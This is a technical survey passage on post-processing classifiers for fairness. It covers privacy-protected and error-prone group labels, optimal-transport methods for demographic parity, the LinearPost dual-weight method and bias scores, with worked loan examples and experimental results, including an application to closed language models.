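Privacy affects the bound through C, which is close to 1 when ε is large and grows like 1/ε when ε is small. Since C is squared in a bound that shrinks with √n, the required sample grows with C⁴. It also grows with the fourth power of 1 over the smallest cell's share, whereas in Woodworth and colleagues' result it grows with the first power. By this formula, with two groups, ε = 1.1 and a rarest cell of 5%, an unfairness of 0.05 with 95% probability would take about 300 billion people.

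The actual cost is much lower. In a large sample, if the two groups have similar rates, the variance of a recovered rate exceeds the variance with true labels by a factor of about

1 + e^ε / ((e^ε − 1)² × s)

where s is the group's share of the people with that outcome. The sample has to grow by the same factor.

| Privacy level (ε) | True labels | Extra sample, equal groups | Extra sample, group with a 10% share | C⁴ |
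|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 1.1 times | 1.6 times | 1.2 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 2.5 times | 8.5 times | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 200 times | 1,000 times | 12,000 |

False labels reduce accuracy most for small groups. If a group makes up 10% of the population and a quarter of all labels are false, three-quarters of the people who report belonging to it do not. The bank has to subtract their approvals from the total, and any sampling error in that large number carries over into the small group's estimated approval rate.

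As in the original two-step procedure, the bound on unfairness does not depend on the complexity of the model class. The bound on the error rate depends on both complexity and privacy. In an experiment on 48,842 census income records with sex as the group, the corrected classifier was fairer than the classifier from the first step at every privacy level. It was also less accurate, but the gap in accuracy shrank as privacy weakened.

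In *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues studied central privacy, where a trusted party holds the true labels and adds noise only to what it releases. One of their algorithms is a private version of Hardt and colleagues' correction. They found that the conflict between fairness, accuracy and privacy can be milder if the final rule is allowed to use group membership. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data generated under differential privacy, reports that correction after training reduced gaps between groups more than methods that act earlier, and that equalized odds correction behaved similarly at every privacy level.

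Randomised group labels can even improve fairness if the model uses them as an input in training. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, 2025) reviews evidence that central privacy often makes classifiers less fair and local privacy often makes them fairer. It then derives the randomisation that most reduces the dependence between outcomes and group labels in the training data. This weakens the link that a model could learn, whereas a bank correcting a finished classifier needs to reconstruct that link.

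### Labels with errors of an unknown kind

Mozannar and colleagues can correct for errors in their group labels because they know how often errors occur and that, given a person's true group, nothing else about the person affects the errors. Neither condition is guaranteed for crowdsourced labels or for labels from a model that predicts the group.

*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* studies a bank that runs the ordinary program on faulty group labels but knows the true group when it decides, as in the third row of the table above. The correction never widens either gap if two conditions hold. Among people with the same group and outcome, label errors must be unrelated to the base output, and for each outcome, the two groups' label error rates must add up to at most 1. The faulty labels then make the classifier look fairer than it is, so the program corrects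 it in the right direction but too little. If either condition fails, the correction can make the classifier less fair.

The paper tested this on 1,885 records of drug use, with a model that predicted each person's sex from two personality scores and was wrong 40% of the time. For amphetamines, one gap fell from 0.085 to 0.076 and the other from 0.106 to 0.065. For cannabis, one gap rose from 0.052 to 0.073, which the paper attributes to the small sample. On census income data, the paper introduced errors only in the labels of people whom the base classifier had misclassified, which violates the first condition. The gaps grew sharply even at moderate error rates.

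*Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2022) allows the errors in the guessed groups to depend on anything. The true gap then cannot be calculated, but the paper derives its largest possible value using only the guessed groups and the overall error rates of the guesses. Suppose the four combinations of group and outcome are equally common and the guess is wrong for 2% of people, half in each direction. The true gap could then be as large as 0.08 even if the apparent gap is zero. If each group's members with a given outcome make up only 5% of the population, it could be as large as 0.40.

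Their linear program finds the remapping with the smallest worst case. If the errors in the two directions are equally common, this amounts to equalizing the rates across the guessed groups. Otherwise the best remapping leaves a deliberate gap between the guessed groups. (The printed program reverses two signs from the theorem behind it, and the theorem's version is the correct one.)

Bharti and colleagues tested the program on chest X-rays, using a model that predicted the patient's sex with 2.3% error. The program reduced the guaranteed upper bound on the gap in true positive rates from about 0.10 to 0.06. Equalizing across the predicted sexes gave a weaker guarantee but a smaller actual gap. They could measure the actual gap only because their data also recorded the patients' sex, which someone who needs the method would not have. Xian and Zhao instead use predicted group probabilities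 in the decision rule itself.

Missing labels are easier to handle than false ones. *FairSplit* (2026) tested a training method on photographs of faces, where an ordinary model's rates of positive predictions differed by 53 points between groups. The method reduced this gap to 28 points when 30% of the group labels were missing, but the gap stayed at 53 points when 30% were flipped at random. Randomised response, which flips labels to protect privacy, has a 30% error rate at an ε of about 0.85, so a method that treats such labels as correct may not reduce the gap at all.

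Mozannar and colleagues show when a bank can estimate rates using only the people who stated their group. If the decision to report depends only on a person's group and outcome, the rates within each group-and-outcome cell are still correct, and the effective sample size in a cell is the number of people in it who reported. If the decision also depends on features that the classifier uses, the rates are biased.

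Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, report that only about 6% of LinkedIn's American members have stated their race or ethnicity, and that these members are not representative. Statistical adjustments for who responds recovered the direction of the gaps between groups but not their size, which a correction needs. LinkedIn's system, which measures gaps but does not correct them, therefore applies randomised response to the stated labels and combines them with probabilities estimated from names and locations. The team rejected an earlier design that would have stored the randomised labels, because it did not want to keep a table linking members to races, some of them deliberately false.

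## Equal selection rates over many classes: the transport program

Demographic parity needs no true outcomes. With many classes, it requires each class to receive the same share of every group. In *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, first posted in 2022 and published in 2023, Xian, Yin and Zhao proved that finding the most accurate classifier that meets this condition is an optimal transport problem, which is a kind of linear program. The method assumes that the bank knows each person's group and has a score vector for them, which lists the estimated probability of every class. (Xian and Zhao's later framework extends it to other criteria and unknown groups.)

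### Moving one distribution onto another

Suppose a firm has 60 crates in warehouse A and 40 in warehouse B, and two shops each need 50. Sending a crate from A costs 1 to the first shop and 3 to the second, while sending one from B costs 2 and 1. A transport plan lists how many crates travel each route. If both warehouses split their stock evenly between the shops, the total cost is 180. The cheapest plan sends 50 crates from A to the first shop, and the other 10 from A and all 40 from B to the second, for a total of 120. A linear program can find this plan because the cost is linear in the numbers of crates, and so are the conditions that every warehouse empties and every shop gets its 50 crates.

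The same program works for probability distributions, with shares of a population in place of crates. A plan is then called a coupling. If the cost of a route is the distance between its ends, the lowest total cost is called the Wasserstein distance, and it measures how far apart the two distributions are. Given several distributions, their barycenter is the distribution with the smallest weighted average distance from them.

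*Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) describes how to use a barycenter when a model predicts a number. The owner learns the distribution of predictions in each group, finds the barycenter, and moves each group's predictions onto it, changing them as little as possible. For example, two groups of equal size might have predicted incomes of $20,000 and $40,000 in one and $40,000 and $80,000 in the other. If change is measured by squared distance, their barycenter is $30,000 and $60,000.

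### The program for classes

A classifier must output one of the classes, so the common distribution has to lie on the classes. Let rₐ(s) be the share of group a with score vector s, and let γₐ(s, j) be the share of group a that has score s and receives class j. Dividing γₐ(s, j) by rₐ(s) gives the mixing probability. If sⱼ is the true probability of class j, a person with score s who receives class j is misclassified with probability 1 − sⱼ. This probability equals half the sum of the absolute differences between s and the vector with a 1 for class j and 0 elsewhere, so it is a distance and the problem is a barycenter problem.

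If group a makes up a share wₐ of the population, the program is to minimise

Σₐ wₐ Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − sⱼ) γₐ(s, j)

subject to

- γₐ(s, j) ≥ 0
- Σⱼ γₐ(s, j) = rₐ(s) for every group a and score value s
- Σₛ γₐ(s, j) = qⱼ for every group a and class j

The unknowns are the couplings γₐ and the common distribution q. If q were fixed in advance, the program would split into a separate transport problem for each group. Leaving q free allows the program to minimize the total transport cost across groups over q as well. To allow a tolerance of α, the last condition is relaxed so that each group's share can differ from qⱼ by at most α/2. With ten groups, this takes 10 comparisons per class instead of 45 between pairs of groups.

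When the scores are the true probabilities, the program's minimum is the lowest error rate that any fair classifier can reach, even one that uses every feature and randomizes its decisions. This is because people in the same group with the same true probabilities are interchangeable, which is also the reasoning behind Hardt and colleagues' result for ideal scores.

### Three loan decisions

Suppose a bank can refuse an applicant, offer a small loan or offer a large one. Each applicant would default on any loan, could repay only a small one, or could repay a large one, and a decision that doesn't match the applicant's ability to repay is a mistake. The scores take three values.

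| Score | Would default | Could repay a small loan only | Could repay a large loan | People in group 0 | People in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 120 | 200 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 180 | 120 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 300 | 80 |

Without a correction, the bank refuses applicants with low scores, gives small loans to those with middle scores and gives large loans to those with high scores. It makes 438 mistakes on average. Half of group 0 gets a large loan, compared with a fifth of group 1. The bank refuses a fifth of group 0 and half of group 1.

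Giving either group the other's distribution of decisions would add 72 mistakes. The program instead moves both groups to a new distribution, with 20% refusals, 60% small loans and 20% large loans. In group 0, 180 of the 300 people with high scores get a small loan instead of a large one, which adds 0.1 mistakes per person. In group 1, 120 of the 200 people with low scores get a small loan instead of a refusal, which adds 0.2 mistakes per person. The correction adds 42 mistakes in total, or 28 with a tolerance of 0.10.

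The program equalizes large-loan rates by taking large loans from group 0, without giving any more to group 1. This is the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize. Of the 120 people in group 1 who gain a small loan, on average 48 can repay it and 72 can't.

Two combinations of group and score need a lottery here. In general, with G groups and k classes, a corner solution under exact parity needs lotteries for at most (G − 1)(k − 1) combinations. For two groups and ten classes, the maximum is 9, while equalized odds for a classifier with ten outputs can require up to 90 additional non-zero probabilities.

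### How many people the program needs

The fitting step uses scores and groups but no true outcomes, as Xian and Zhao point out for their more general version. The program is therefore easier to estimate than the one for equalized odds.

Suppose first that the scores take v different values. Let Dₐ be half the sum of the absolute errors in the estimated shares rₐ(s). As before, each class's share of group a is off by at most Dₐ after remapping, so the gap between two groups is at most α plus the sum of their Dₐ values. If the scores are the true probabilities and the bank knows the group shares, the excess loss is at most 2 Σₐ wₐ Dₐ. The factor of 2 appears because applying the fitted plan to the real population and adapting the best fair plan to the sample can each add a loss of up to Σₐ wₐ Dₐ.

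With nₐ people sampled from group a, the following holds for every group at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

Dₐ ≤ ½ √((v − 1)/nₐ) + √(ln(G/δ)/(2nₐ))

The number of classes does not appear, but it usually determines v. For example, scores rounded to steps of 0.1 can take 11 values with two classes and 92,378 with ten.

If the scores are continuous, almost every sampled person has a different score, so v is as large as the sample and the bound is useless. The couplings also specify decisions only for scores in the sample, so they don't cover a new applicant with a different score. A simpler form of the solution avoids both problems. In each group, the bank adds a fixed offset to each class's score and picks the class with the highest total. This rule generalises the group thresholds used for yes-or-no decisions. In the loan example, group 0's offset is −0.10 for large loans relative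 to small ones, which puts its high scorers exactly on the border between the two.

Under such a rule, a person receives class j if sⱼ exceeds every other score by at least some margin. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025), which combines differential privacy with demographic parity, relies on the sampling error of the same kind of region. Such a region has only k − 1 margins, one for each other class, and a multivariate version of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error for all choices of margins at once. If the error in every class's share is at most t, the gap between groups is at most α + 2t, plus a tiny amount from the few sampled people whose decisions the program splits.

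The table gives the number of people that suffices in each of two groups for t = 0.02 with 95% probability.

| Classes (k) | Score values in steps of 0.1 | People per group, by the bound for finite scores | People per group, by the bound for offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 22,000 | 18,000 |
| 3 | 66 | 73,000 | 19,000 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 740,000 | 21,000 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 59 million | 23,000 |

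The last column barely grows, because the number of classes enters this bound only through a logarithm. These are upper bounds, and for two classes the ordinary one-dimensional inequality reduces 18,000 to about 5,500. The excess loss has a similar bound with an extra factor proportional to k, so as the number of classes grows, accuracy may need more data than parity.

Both bounds depend on the size of each group separately, and the smallest group has the largest error. If it makes up 5% of the population, a random sample that includes 21,000 of its members must contain about 420,000 people. Oversampling the group avoids most of this extra sampling, since the program doesn't require outcomes.

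Errors in the scores can also increase the loss. Xian and Zhao prove that the increase is at most the average error in the estimated costs, summed over classes. If the probabilities of three classes are each off by 0.02 on average, the error rate rises by at most 6 percentage points. Errors in the scores do not affect parity, because the constraint involves only the shares of people with each score.

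### Smoothing scores that many people share

Offsets alone can't give different decisions to people with the same score. The 300 high-scoring applicants in group 0 form an atom, a single score value held by a positive share of the population. An offset of −0.10 leaves them all tied, and any other offset gives them all the same decision.

The bank can fix this by adding a small random number to each class's score, drawn separately for every decision. The tie then breaks differently for different people, and the bank can adjust the offset until the right share falls on each side. If the noise is uniform between −σ and σ, an offset of −(0.10 + 0.21σ) gives a large loan to 40% of the 300 applicants, as the program requires. The bank has to solve the program on the noisy scores so that the offsets fit the distribution it will use.

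Xian and Zhao show that uniform noise raises the expected loss by at most kσ/2. In their experiments, σ was 0.0001 times the average of the largest cost per person. For three classes, this limits the increase to about 0.15 mistakes per 1,000 people. The noise still makes the assigned class random for people near a tie.

### Tests on benchmark data

Xian, Yin and Zhao report that their algorithm was effective on benchmark data sets. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints* (2024), which proposes a competing method, tests their algorithm on census income data, the COMPAS records and law school records. The researchers trained networks for 200 epochs (passes through the data) on the census and law school records and for 500 on COMPAS, and compared methods that act before, during and after training. The post-processing methods let them set the gap in selection rates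 directly.

These three data sets are usually treated as yes-or-no problems, for which the transport program reduces to choosing one threshold per group. They are therefore a weak test of its main advantage, handling many classes.

### Parity and true outcomes

Hardt and colleagues objected that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor, and the transport program gives the resulting loss of accuracy. If the bank knew everybody's true class, every change of decision would be a mistake. With two groups, the lowest error rate under demographic parity would be the smaller group's share of the population times half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' class shares. In the first bank example, two-thirds of group 0 and half of group 1 would repay, and group 1 is 40% of the applicants. Even with perfect knowledge, the bank would have to make at least 67 mistakes per 1,000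 applicants, which it would do by lending to 67 people in group 1 who it knows will default.

Refusing 100 good borrowers in group 0 would also achieve parity. In Hardt and colleagues' credit study, parity earned the least profit of the five lending rules.

Xian, Yin and Zhao present their theorem as a description of the trade-off between parity and accuracy. An owner can use it to find out how much accuracy parity would sacrifice before deciding whether to require it, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer parity to another criterion. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (2021), which proposes another correction for demographic parity, similarly limits its conclusions to "the narrow technical definition of statistical parity".

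The best argument for ignoring true outcomes is that the recorded ones may be wrong. If a bank's records show more defaults in one group because earlier lenders charged its members higher interest, equalized odds takes those defaults as given, but parity does not use them. The transport program avoids this problem only in its constraints, because its costs come from scores trained on the recorded outcomes. The same share of each group gets loans, but the old records still influence which members get them.

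A compromise is to require parity only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as income. The program then splits into a separate barycenter problem for each income band, and each band needs its own sample. If a group of 20,000 people is spread evenly over ten bands, the errors in its estimated shares are about three times as large within each band as in the whole group. Somebody also has to decide which features are legitimate, and a feature like income may reflect past discrimination.

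## A program over individual predictions and its dual weights

The transport program requires each applicant's group when the bank makes its decision, and the bank often doesn't have it. LinearPost, a method by Xian and Zhao, can use a predicted group instead. It solves one linear program, with separate unknowns for each sampled person, for demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds. The bank keeps only a small set of weights from the solution and uses them to decide about new applicants.

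### Six kinds of applicant

Suppose a bank knows whether each of 1,000 applicants lives in the north or the south of a city, but not which of two groups they belong to. Each group has 500 members, and group 1 makes up a quarter of the northern applicants and three-quarters of the southern ones. A model predicts each applicant's chance of repaying. The bank wants demographic parity with a tolerance of 0.05.

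| District | Chance of repaying | Applicants | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.90 | 250 | Approve | Approve |
| North | 0.60 | 150 | Approve | Refuse a third |
| North | 0.30 | 100 | Refuse | Refuse |
| South | 0.90 | 140 | Approve | Approve |
| South | 0.45 | 160 | Refuse | Approve |
| South | 0.30 | 200 | Refuse | Refuse |

Before the correction, the bank expects 261 mistakes and approval rates of 67% in group 0 and 41% in group 1. Each approval in the north widens the gap by 0.001 on average, and each approval in the south narrows it by the same amount, so the bank has to change 210 decisions to bring the gap down from 0.26 to 0.05. It starts with the changes that add the fewest expected mistakes. Approving the 160 southern applicants with a chance of 0.45 adds 0.1 mistakes each. The next fewest come from refusing northern applicants with a chance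 of 0.60, which adds 0.2 each, and the bank refuses 50 of them. The expected total rises to 287 mistakes.

LinearPost's program finds this solution without anyone having to rank the changes. For person i, let rᵢ(j) be the predicted loss from giving them class j, and let πᵢ(j) be the probability that they receive it. Let gᵢ(b) be the predicted probability that they belong to set b. Under demographic parity the sets are the groups, and under equalized odds they are the cells. P(b) is the average of gᵢ(b) over the n sampled people. The program is to minimise

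(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢ(j) πᵢ(j)

subject to

- πᵢ(j) ≥ 0 and Σⱼ πᵢ(j) = 1 for every person i
- |(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ(b) πᵢ(j) / P(b) − q| ≤ α/2 for every set b and class j that the criterion covers

The sum in the second condition is the rate at which members of set b receive class j. Sets whose rates must match share a central value q, which is also an unknown.

### The price of unfairness

The weights come from the dual program, whose unknowns measure how much loosening each constraint would reduce the bank's mistakes. In the example, the main unknown, λ, sets the penalty for exceeding the tolerance. Suppose the bank may exceed the tolerance but must minimize its mistakes per applicant plus λ(gap − 0.05). The added term is never positive for a rule that respects the tolerance, so for any λ ≥ 0 the minimum is at most the number of mistakes per applicant that the best fair rule makes.

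The dual program maximizes this lower bound over the dual weight. By strong duality, a standard theorem, the highest bound equals the minimum of the original program. In the example, the best weight is 0.2, which adds 0.2 to the loss for every approval in the north and subtracts 0.2 from the loss for every approval in the south. If each applicant gets the decision with the lower adjusted loss, the total is 297. Subtracting 10 for the gap that the tolerance allows (0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000) gives 287, the same total as before. At this weight, raising the tolerance by 0.01 would prevent 2 mistakes.

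Once the price is fixed, nothing links one applicant's decision to another's. The best fair rule pays at most nothing, so its total cannot exceed 287, which is already the lowest possible total. It must therefore give every person a decision with the lowest adjusted cost. This property is called complementary slackness. It applies to any number of classes and sets, where the dual is to maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ φᵢ − (α/2) Σ |ψ(j, b)|

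subject to

- φᵢ ≤ rᵢ(j) − Σ_b gᵢ(b) ψ(j, b) / P(b) for every person i and class j
- the ψ(j, b) add up to zero over the sets whose rates must match

Here φᵢ is person i's lowest adjusted cost, and the ψ(j, b) are the prices. With w(j, b) = −ψ(j, b) / P(b), the optimal rule gives a person the class with the smallest value of

r(j) + Σ_b g(b) w(j, b)

Xian and Zhao call the second term the fairness risk. It lowers the total risk of assigning a class to people who probably belong to a set that would otherwise receive it too rarely. In the example, the weights for an approval are 0.4 for group 0 and −0.4 for group 1, so a northern applicant's fairness risk is 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2.

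For yes-or-no decisions, the rule is a threshold. The weights give group 0 a threshold of 0.7 and group 1 a threshold of 0.3. Each applicant's threshold is the average of the two, weighted by their chance of belonging to each group, so it is 0.6 in the north and 0.4 in the south. A member of group 1 in the north therefore faces a higher threshold than a member of group 0 in the south. If the bank knew everybody's group, it could close the gap by approving 105 southern members of group 1 with a chance of 0.45, which would add 10.5 mistakes instead of 26.

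All 150 northern applicants with a chance of 0.60 have equal adjusted costs, so the weights don't determine which third of them the bank refuses. LinearPost breaks such ties with the same small random noise that smooths scores in the transport program.

### How few numbers the bank estimates

In Xian and Zhao's largest problem, the program covers 55,080 biographies and 28 occupations, so it has about 1.5 million mixing probabilities. Under equalized odds for two groups, it has 1,568 weights (2 groups × 28 true occupations × 28 predicted ones). With two classes and two groups, there are at most 8. A larger sample adds mixing probabilities but no weights. Like the offsets in the transport program, the weights apply to people outside the sample.

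The fitted rule can therefore overfit only as much as a rule with that many weights can. Suppose the bank fixes its predictors first and then fits the weights on n other people. With k classes and B sets, and with probability at least 1 − δ, Xian and Zhao prove that

unfairness ≤ α + C₁ / (smallest P(b)) × √((kB ln k + ln(B/δ)) / n)

excess loss ≤ C₂ / (α × smallest P(b)) × √(ln(B/δ) / n) + C₃ k √((kB ln k + ln(B/δ)) / n)

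where the excess loss compares the rule with the best fair rule for the given predictors, no single decision has a loss above 1, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants that the paper doesn't specify. For demographic parity with two classes, two groups and 17,095 people, the square root in the first bound is about 0.02 when δ is 0.05. For equalized odds on the biographies, it is 0.31 before dividing by the share of the smallest cell. The theorem is therefore much less informative when there are many classes.

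### Three criteria, with or without the group

To change the criterion, the bank changes the sets and the predictions of who belongs to them.

| Criterion | Sets | Predictions if the bank knows the group | Predictions if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Groups | Outcome | Outcome, and group |
| Equal opportunity | Group members whose true outcome is 1 | Outcome | Group and outcome jointly |
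| Equalized odds | Cells | Outcome | Group and outcome jointly |

A bank that knows the group needs no extra model, because the chance that a member of group 1 belongs to the cell of good borrowers is their predicted chance of repaying. If the bank doesn't know the group, it needs a joint prediction of group and repayment. A northern applicant with a 0.60 chance of repaying and a 0.25 chance of being in group 1 has a 0.15 chance of being a good borrower in group 1, provided that group and repayment are independent among applicants with the same data.

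Fitting the weights doesn't require labels, even for equalized odds. The earlier equalized odds programs needed records of who repaid, but LinearPost uses averages of predictions instead. The bank still needs labelled data to train the predictors.

When the bank knows the group, equalized odds usually leads to one threshold per group. Hardt and colleagues' solution sometimes mixes two thresholds in one group, and LinearPost gets this effect from the noise. Within a group, the difference between the adjusted costs of approving and refusing is a linear function of the predicted chance of repaying, so it can be zero over a range of scores only if it is zero everywhere. To reproduce this mixing, the weights therefore make the two costs nearly equal at every score in that group, and the tiny noise strongly influences who gets a loan.

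### When the group predictor is wrong

Errors in the predicted losses cost only accuracy, as with the transport program, but errors in the predicted memberships affect fairness too. (Under equalized odds, a known group doesn't avoid the second problem, because the outcome model supplies the memberships too.) Let ε measure the membership error. For each set b, it averages the absolute difference between the predicted g(b)/P(b) and the true one, and ε is the largest of these averages. Xian and Zhao's sensitivity theorem then gives

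unfairness ≤ α + ε

excess loss ≤ 2ε / (α + ε)

if no decision has a loss above 1. The second bound worsens as the tolerance shrinks. According to the wrong predictions, the best fair rule may have a gap of α + ε, so it may lie outside the program's feasible region. The proof shrinks this apparent gap by replacing a share ε/(α + ε) of the rule's decisions with one fixed class, which treats everybody alike. The new rule fits inside the tolerance, and the program's solution must have a loss at least as low. Replacing that share of decisions can add at most ε/(α + ε) to the loss, so the factor of 2 is unnecessary.

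Xian and Zhao show with an example that the loss can be this sensitive. Suppose half of all applicants would repay, and the bank can tell exactly who they are but doesn't know any applicant's group. The group predictor slightly exaggerates the link between group and repayment. In each row below, lending to exactly the people who would repay is fair enough, so the best fair rule makes no mistakes.

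| Tolerance | True share who would repay, by group | Share implied by the predictor | Error rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 60% and 40% | 61% and 39% | 4.5% |
| 0.02 | 51% and 49% | 52% and 48% | 25% |
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 51% and 49% | 50% |

In the second row, the program uses an estimated gap of 0.04, but the true gap is 0.02. To halve the gap, the bank has to refuse half of the people who would repay. In the last row, the estimated gap is 0.02 but there is no true gap. Without group labels, the bank can remove the estimated gap only by ignoring the information about repayment. Earlier, the bank knew everybody's group and could adjust the groups separately, so errors in the estimated rates changed the minimum loss by no more than the size of the errors.

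A bank that can estimate ε can avoid this excess loss by running the program with a tolerance of α + ε, just as a looser tolerance earlier allowed for sampling error. The true unfairness may then be as high as α + 2ε.

### Calibrated group predictions

The bound α + ε is pessimistic because it includes all the predictor's errors about individuals, many of which don't add to the rule's unfairness. A group predictor is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people it gives a 30% chance of belonging to group 1 do belong to it. LinearPost's guarantee requires a stronger property, a form of the multicalibration that Globus-Harris and colleagues required of scores. Every predicted membership must be right on average among people who share the same predicted losses and predicted memberships. The rule's unfairness is then at most α, even if the predictor predicts individuals' groups poorly.

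This works because the rule treats everyone with the same predictions alike, so a group's approval rate depends only on the share of its members with each combination of predictions. In the example, a predictor that gives every northern applicant a 25% chance of being in group 1 is crude, but it is good enough if 25% of the northern applicants at each of the three scores are in group 1.

The estimated group shares must be accurate at each repayment probability within a district, not just for the district overall. Suppose group 1 still makes up 75% of southern applicants, but only 60% of those with a 0.45 chance of repaying. The correction approves these 160 people to raise group 1's approval rate, and 64 of them are in group 0 instead of the expected 40. The resulting gap is 0.146, almost three times the tolerance.

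Xian and Zhao calibrated their predictors with Platt scaling on small data sets and isotonic regression on larger ones. Neither method guarantees the full condition. Calibration often made the results fairer, more accurate or both, but not on every data set. It also requires labelled data, so a bank that wants very small gaps needs labels for that step, though not for the program itself.

### Bias scores

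*Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2024) derives the same kind of rule for yes-or-no decisions by choosing which of the base classifier's decisions to reverse. Each person's bias score is the amount by which reversing their decision would narrow the gap, divided by the expected number of extra mistakes. In the example, the score is 10 for southern applicants with a chance of 0.45, 5 for northern ones with 0.60, 2.5 for southern ones with 0.30 and 1.25 for northern ones with 0.90. The other two kinds of applicant have negative scores because reversing their decisions would widen the gap.

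Under demographic parity or equal opportunity, the best fair rule reverses every decision whose bias score is above a cutoff. In the example, the cutoff is 5, which is 1 divided by the dual weight of 0.2. Equalized odds has two gaps and therefore two scores per person, so there is no single ranking of people. The rule reverses a decision when a weighted sum of the two scores exceeds 1. On 1,200 synthetic points, Chen and colleagues found that some decisions reversed at a tolerance of 0.15 were not reversed at a tolerance of 0.01.

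The methods differ more in how they find the weights. Chen and colleagues search for them on a validation set that records true groups and outcomes. For equalized odds, they pick up to 5,000 people, draw the line through every pair of them in the plane of the two scores, and keep the most accurate line that meets the tolerance. This can produce about 12.5 million candidate lines, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of constraints. The advantage is that the search measures the gap using true labels. In their error bounds, a poor predictor makes the rule less accurate but not less fair, and the unfairness exceeds the tolerance by at most a sampling error of order √(ln n / n). LinearPost doesn't need those labels, but it relies on the predicted memberships being accurate.

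Sampling error can still be large compared with a strict tolerance. Chen and colleagues tested six tasks, each with a different pairing of facial attribute and group, on 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The table gives the equalized odds gap on the test photographs, in percentage points, for two of these tasks.

| Correction | "Big nose", by sex: accuracy | Gap | "Attractive", by age: accuracy | Gap |
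|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 44.9 | 82.0% | 24.7 |
| Bias scores, limit 10 | 83.5% | 8.4 | 79.7% | 10.9 |
| Bias scores, limit 5 | 83.3% | 4.3 | 78.2% | 6.6 |
| Bias scores, limit 1 | 83.2% | 1.7 | 76.9% | 2.0 |
| Hardt and colleagues' method | 78.2% | 0.5 | 71.4% | 3.4 |
| Contrastive training for fairness | 82.9% | 5.0 | 79.1% | 12.4 |

Removing nearly all of a 45-point gap lowered accuracy by less than one point in the first task, while removing a gap about half as large lowered it by five points in the second. With a limit of 1, the test gap exceeded the limit in all six tasks, ranging from 1.7 to 4.0 points. On the COMPAS records, where the rule was chosen using data from only 1,056 people, the gaps on new people were well above the limits.

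### Ties and many classes

Both results assume that ties almost never happen or that added noise breaks them. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) proves without this assumption that, for any number of classes, some optimal fair rule always chooses among the classes with the best adjusted score. Its fairness criteria limit how far each group may differ from the whole population, so two groups may differ from each other by up to twice that limit.

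The theorem doesn't specify how to divide people whose scores are tied between classes, so the paper adds a small reward for spreading probability over several classes. The chance of class j becomes proportional to exp(βⱼ/τ), where βⱼ is the adjusted score and τ sets the size of the reward. The dual problem is then smooth and convex, so gradient descent can find the weights without a linear programming solver. The reward raises the loss by at most τ ln k, which is about 0.002 for ten classes and τ = 0.001. But τ shouldn't be too small, because the bound on unfairness has a sampling term that grows like 1/τ.

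The same weights also give a loss function for training a fair model from the start. The paper reports that its method balanced accuracy and fairness better than LinearPost and other corrections on four data sets. The advantage was clearest for the training version, which was compared only with other training methods.

### LinearPost in experiments

Xian and Zhao tested LinearPost on four datasets, without giving it the group at decision time. Two of them record whether people earn over $50,000, with sex as the group. The newer and larger of these also has a harder version with five income brackets and five racial groups. The other two datasets are the COMPAS records and a set of 393,423 online biographies used to identify each person's occupation. The table gives the average time a commercial solver needed on a large cloud server at a tolerance of 0.001.

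| Data | Classes | Groups | People in the program | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 2 | 2 | 1,847 | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Census income, older | 2 | 2 | 17,095 | 0.6 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Census income, newer | 2 | 2 | 116,515 | 5 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Census income, newer | 5 | 5 | 116,515 | 16–18 seconds | 77–88 seconds |
| Biographies | 28 | 2 | 55,080 | 39 seconds | 47 minutes |

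Among the methods applied after training, LinearPost had the best balance of accuracy and fairness in most cases, especially with many classes. Chen and colleagues' search sometimes reached smaller fairness gaps but took much longer. A third method, which changes the scores as little as possible, ran out of memory on equalized odds with many classes. Two methods that act during training were sometimes more accurate than LinearPost, but in most cases couldn't reach gaps as small. Xian and Zhao attribute this to optimisation, since a solver finds the exact optimum of a linear program, while fair training must balance conflicting goals and may stop early.

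At small tolerances, the gap on new people often stayed above the limit, and accuracy fell faster. Xian and Zhao attribute this to overfitted weights and errors in the group predictor, both of which their theorems predict. Models that used the group as an input were more accurate but less fair before correction, and in most cases they had smaller gaps than the other models afterward.

If a bank wants equal treatment for every combination of attributes, the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Five yes-or-no attributes make 32 groups, and equalized odds for a yes-or-no decision then needs up to 128 weights. The correction also applies to only one approval rate. If the bank later lowers its threshold to approve more people, the gaps between groups may reopen, so it has to solve the program again.

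### Correcting a closed language model

LinearPost needs only predictions, so it can also correct a classifier that runs on someone else's language model. Xian and colleagues tested this in 2025 with GPT-4o, whose weights are closed, and three open models (Gemma 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1).

For the census task, they removed sex and race from each record and turned the rest into a short text. One prompt asked the model whether the person earned more than $50,000. Two more asked for the person's race, one assuming the income was above $50,000 and the other assuming it wasn't. The log probabilities of the answer letters gave ten numbers per person, one for each combination of five racial categories and two income levels. A logistic regression on labelled examples calibrated these numbers, and LinearPost computed its weights from the results.

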